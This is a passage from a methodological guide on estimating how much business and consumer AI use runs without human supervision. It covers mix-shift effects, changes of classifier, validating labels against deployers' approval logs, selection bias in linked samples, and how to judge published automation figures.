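0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 75% = 57.5%,

although nothing has changed within either product. With Anthropic's shares for August 2025, about 50% on Claude.ai and 77% on its API, the same shift would add about 8 points.

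This rise reflects a real increase in the share of the country's AI use that is automated, which matters to anyone worried about unsupervised actions. But it doesn't show that people have begun to trust the chat product with more.

To separate the two effects, the analyst can recalculate the total with fixed weights. Suppose that while the mix shifts, the automated share of chat rises from 40% to 44% and that of the API falls from 75% to 70%. The total rises from 47% to 57%. With the first quarter's 80/20 weights, it would have risen 2.2 points, from 47% to 49.2%. With the second quarter's 50/50 weights, it would have fallen half a point, from 57.5% to 57%. Most or all of the ten-point rise therefore came from the change in mix, and whether behaviour within the products became slightly more or slightly less automated depends on the weights. An analyst should calculate both versions and be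 wary of any trend that appears in only one.

The same method works for industries. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI in official filings, separates changes within sectors from changes in how much each sector contributes.

Changes in who uses a product can affect estimates over time. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic (2026) attributes part of this to students' winter holidays and part to new, more casual users. Using fixed weights for work, personal use and coursework would remove much of the effect on the estimate. Another option is to follow the same accounts over time, but people who got little out of the product may have left, making the remaining users atypical.

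When a classifier or survey question changes, applying both versions to the same material shows how much of the difference in results comes from the change. Claude.ai's automation share fell four points from 49% in August 2025. If Anthropic's newer labelling model had put the August share at 46%, three of those points would have come from the labelling and only one from users. To make this comparison, the provider has to keep a sample of old conversations, with permission, or run both classifiers for a month before retiring the old one. A survey can give each version of a question to half its respondents. Goldschlag reports that the Census Bureau's new wording raised the measured share of firms using AI from 10% to 17%.

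A new product default, such as Claude Code's auto mode, can reduce the number of recorded approvals even if users watch as closely as before. If the company changes the default on some plans first, the analyst can estimate the effect by comparing those plans with the others. Otherwise, it is safer to mark a break in the series than to treat the data from before and after the change as one continuous trend.

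The choice of starting date can also create a misleading trend. A series starting in August 2025, when automation on Claude.ai peaked, would show a fall. But Anthropic concluded that the underlying trend was still upward and that the August figure had made the rise look faster than it was.

### Checking against deployers' records

The automated counts in the first table can't come straight from a classifier, because the provider doesn't see reviews that happen in a customer's own systems. Using several classifiers doesn't solve this. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that if models' errors may be related in any way, an analyst can't learn anything about the true share from their labels alone without adding assumptions about those errors. For example, five models might all mistake a scheduled prompt that begins "Please check my invoices" for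 a message from someone at a keyboard, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that a person was there.

The missing information has to come from the deployers. In the example, a classifier labeled half of the 300 million API requests "no person involved" and the other half "person involved". The providers then drew 1,000 requests at random from each half, and the deployers looked up each one in their approval logs by reference number.

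| Classifier's label | Requests (millions) | Automated, out of 1,000 checked | Estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person involved | 150 | 700 | 105 |
| Person involved | 150 | 80 | 12 |

The automated total is 117 million, or 39% of API requests, rather than the 50% based on the classifier's labels. In the first row, 300 of the 1,000 requests had a review that the providers couldn't see. In the second, 80 had no supervision, and the classifier may have mistaken an old message for a live user. This check corrects for both problems, so the analyst doesn't also need to apply the formula for sensitivity and specificity. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* likewise combines a model's labels for every passage with a smaller sample drawn with known probabilities.

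The margin of error on the 39% is about 1.7 points if every checked request comes from a different customer. It rises to about 4 points if each customer supplies ten requests that tend to be alike. The cloud service's customers may work differently, so applying the same 30% rate of hidden review to them would be a further assumption, which the analyst should state.

API customers should be able to take part in the check. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* finds that companies that mainly use APIs can usually work out their usage from existing logs, while those that rely on chat products or developer tools can often see little or none of their token use. The check is therefore most feasible for API customers, whose use is also the most likely to be unattended.

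Approval logs can mislead, so some customers also need to be interviewed. A log can miss a review done in another system, such as the bank's, and it can include approvals by an employee who has stopped reading the output. An interviewer can ask who receives the output, what they do with it and when they last rejected something. The effort is manageable. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. They covered how AI is changing work, but a similar number would be enough to follow up the puzzling cases in a linked sample.

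Providers have already linked usage records to survey answers. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) matched about 9,700 survey respondents with up to 20 of each person's sessions, using privacy-preserving methods. Such samples can be selective. Women made up 12% of the linked respondents, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which account for 4% of US employment. The company also dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions. Researchers studying supervision should select requests first and then contact the customers who sent them, so that they know how much traffic each refusal removes.

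Official records could help correct for refusals. Goldschlag proposes that statistical agencies, under their usual confidentiality rules, match AI companies' business customers to the agencies' own records on nearly all employers. An analyst could then see whether the customers that refused were mostly small firms, or mostly banks, and give more weight to similar customers that answered.

### Judging a published figure

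Most readers will see finished estimates rather than produce their own. A hypothetical headline might read, "Three in four business AI tasks now run without a human, up from 60% last year," based on data from a cloud company that handles 20% of the country's business AI requests.

| Question to ask | What the company's notes on method show |
|---|---|
| Does "automated" mean unsupervised? | No. It means that the customer handed over a task with little back-and-forth |
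| What is the unit? | Requests, not tasks, so one agent's job may count a hundred times |
| How much use does the source cover? | 20%. Even if every label were right, the national share could be anywhere from 15% to 95% |
| Could a request count twice? | Yes. The company added its own application's requests to the cloud's, where they also appear |
| Who checked the labels? | A second AI model, with no customer records |
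| Do both years use the same method and mix? | No. The company changed its classifier and added its coding agent this year |

The notes show only that a classifier labeled about three quarters of the requests on one company's cloud as cases where customers handed over the task with little back-and-forth, counting some requests twice. They don't show how many of those requests ran without a person, or whether that number rose.
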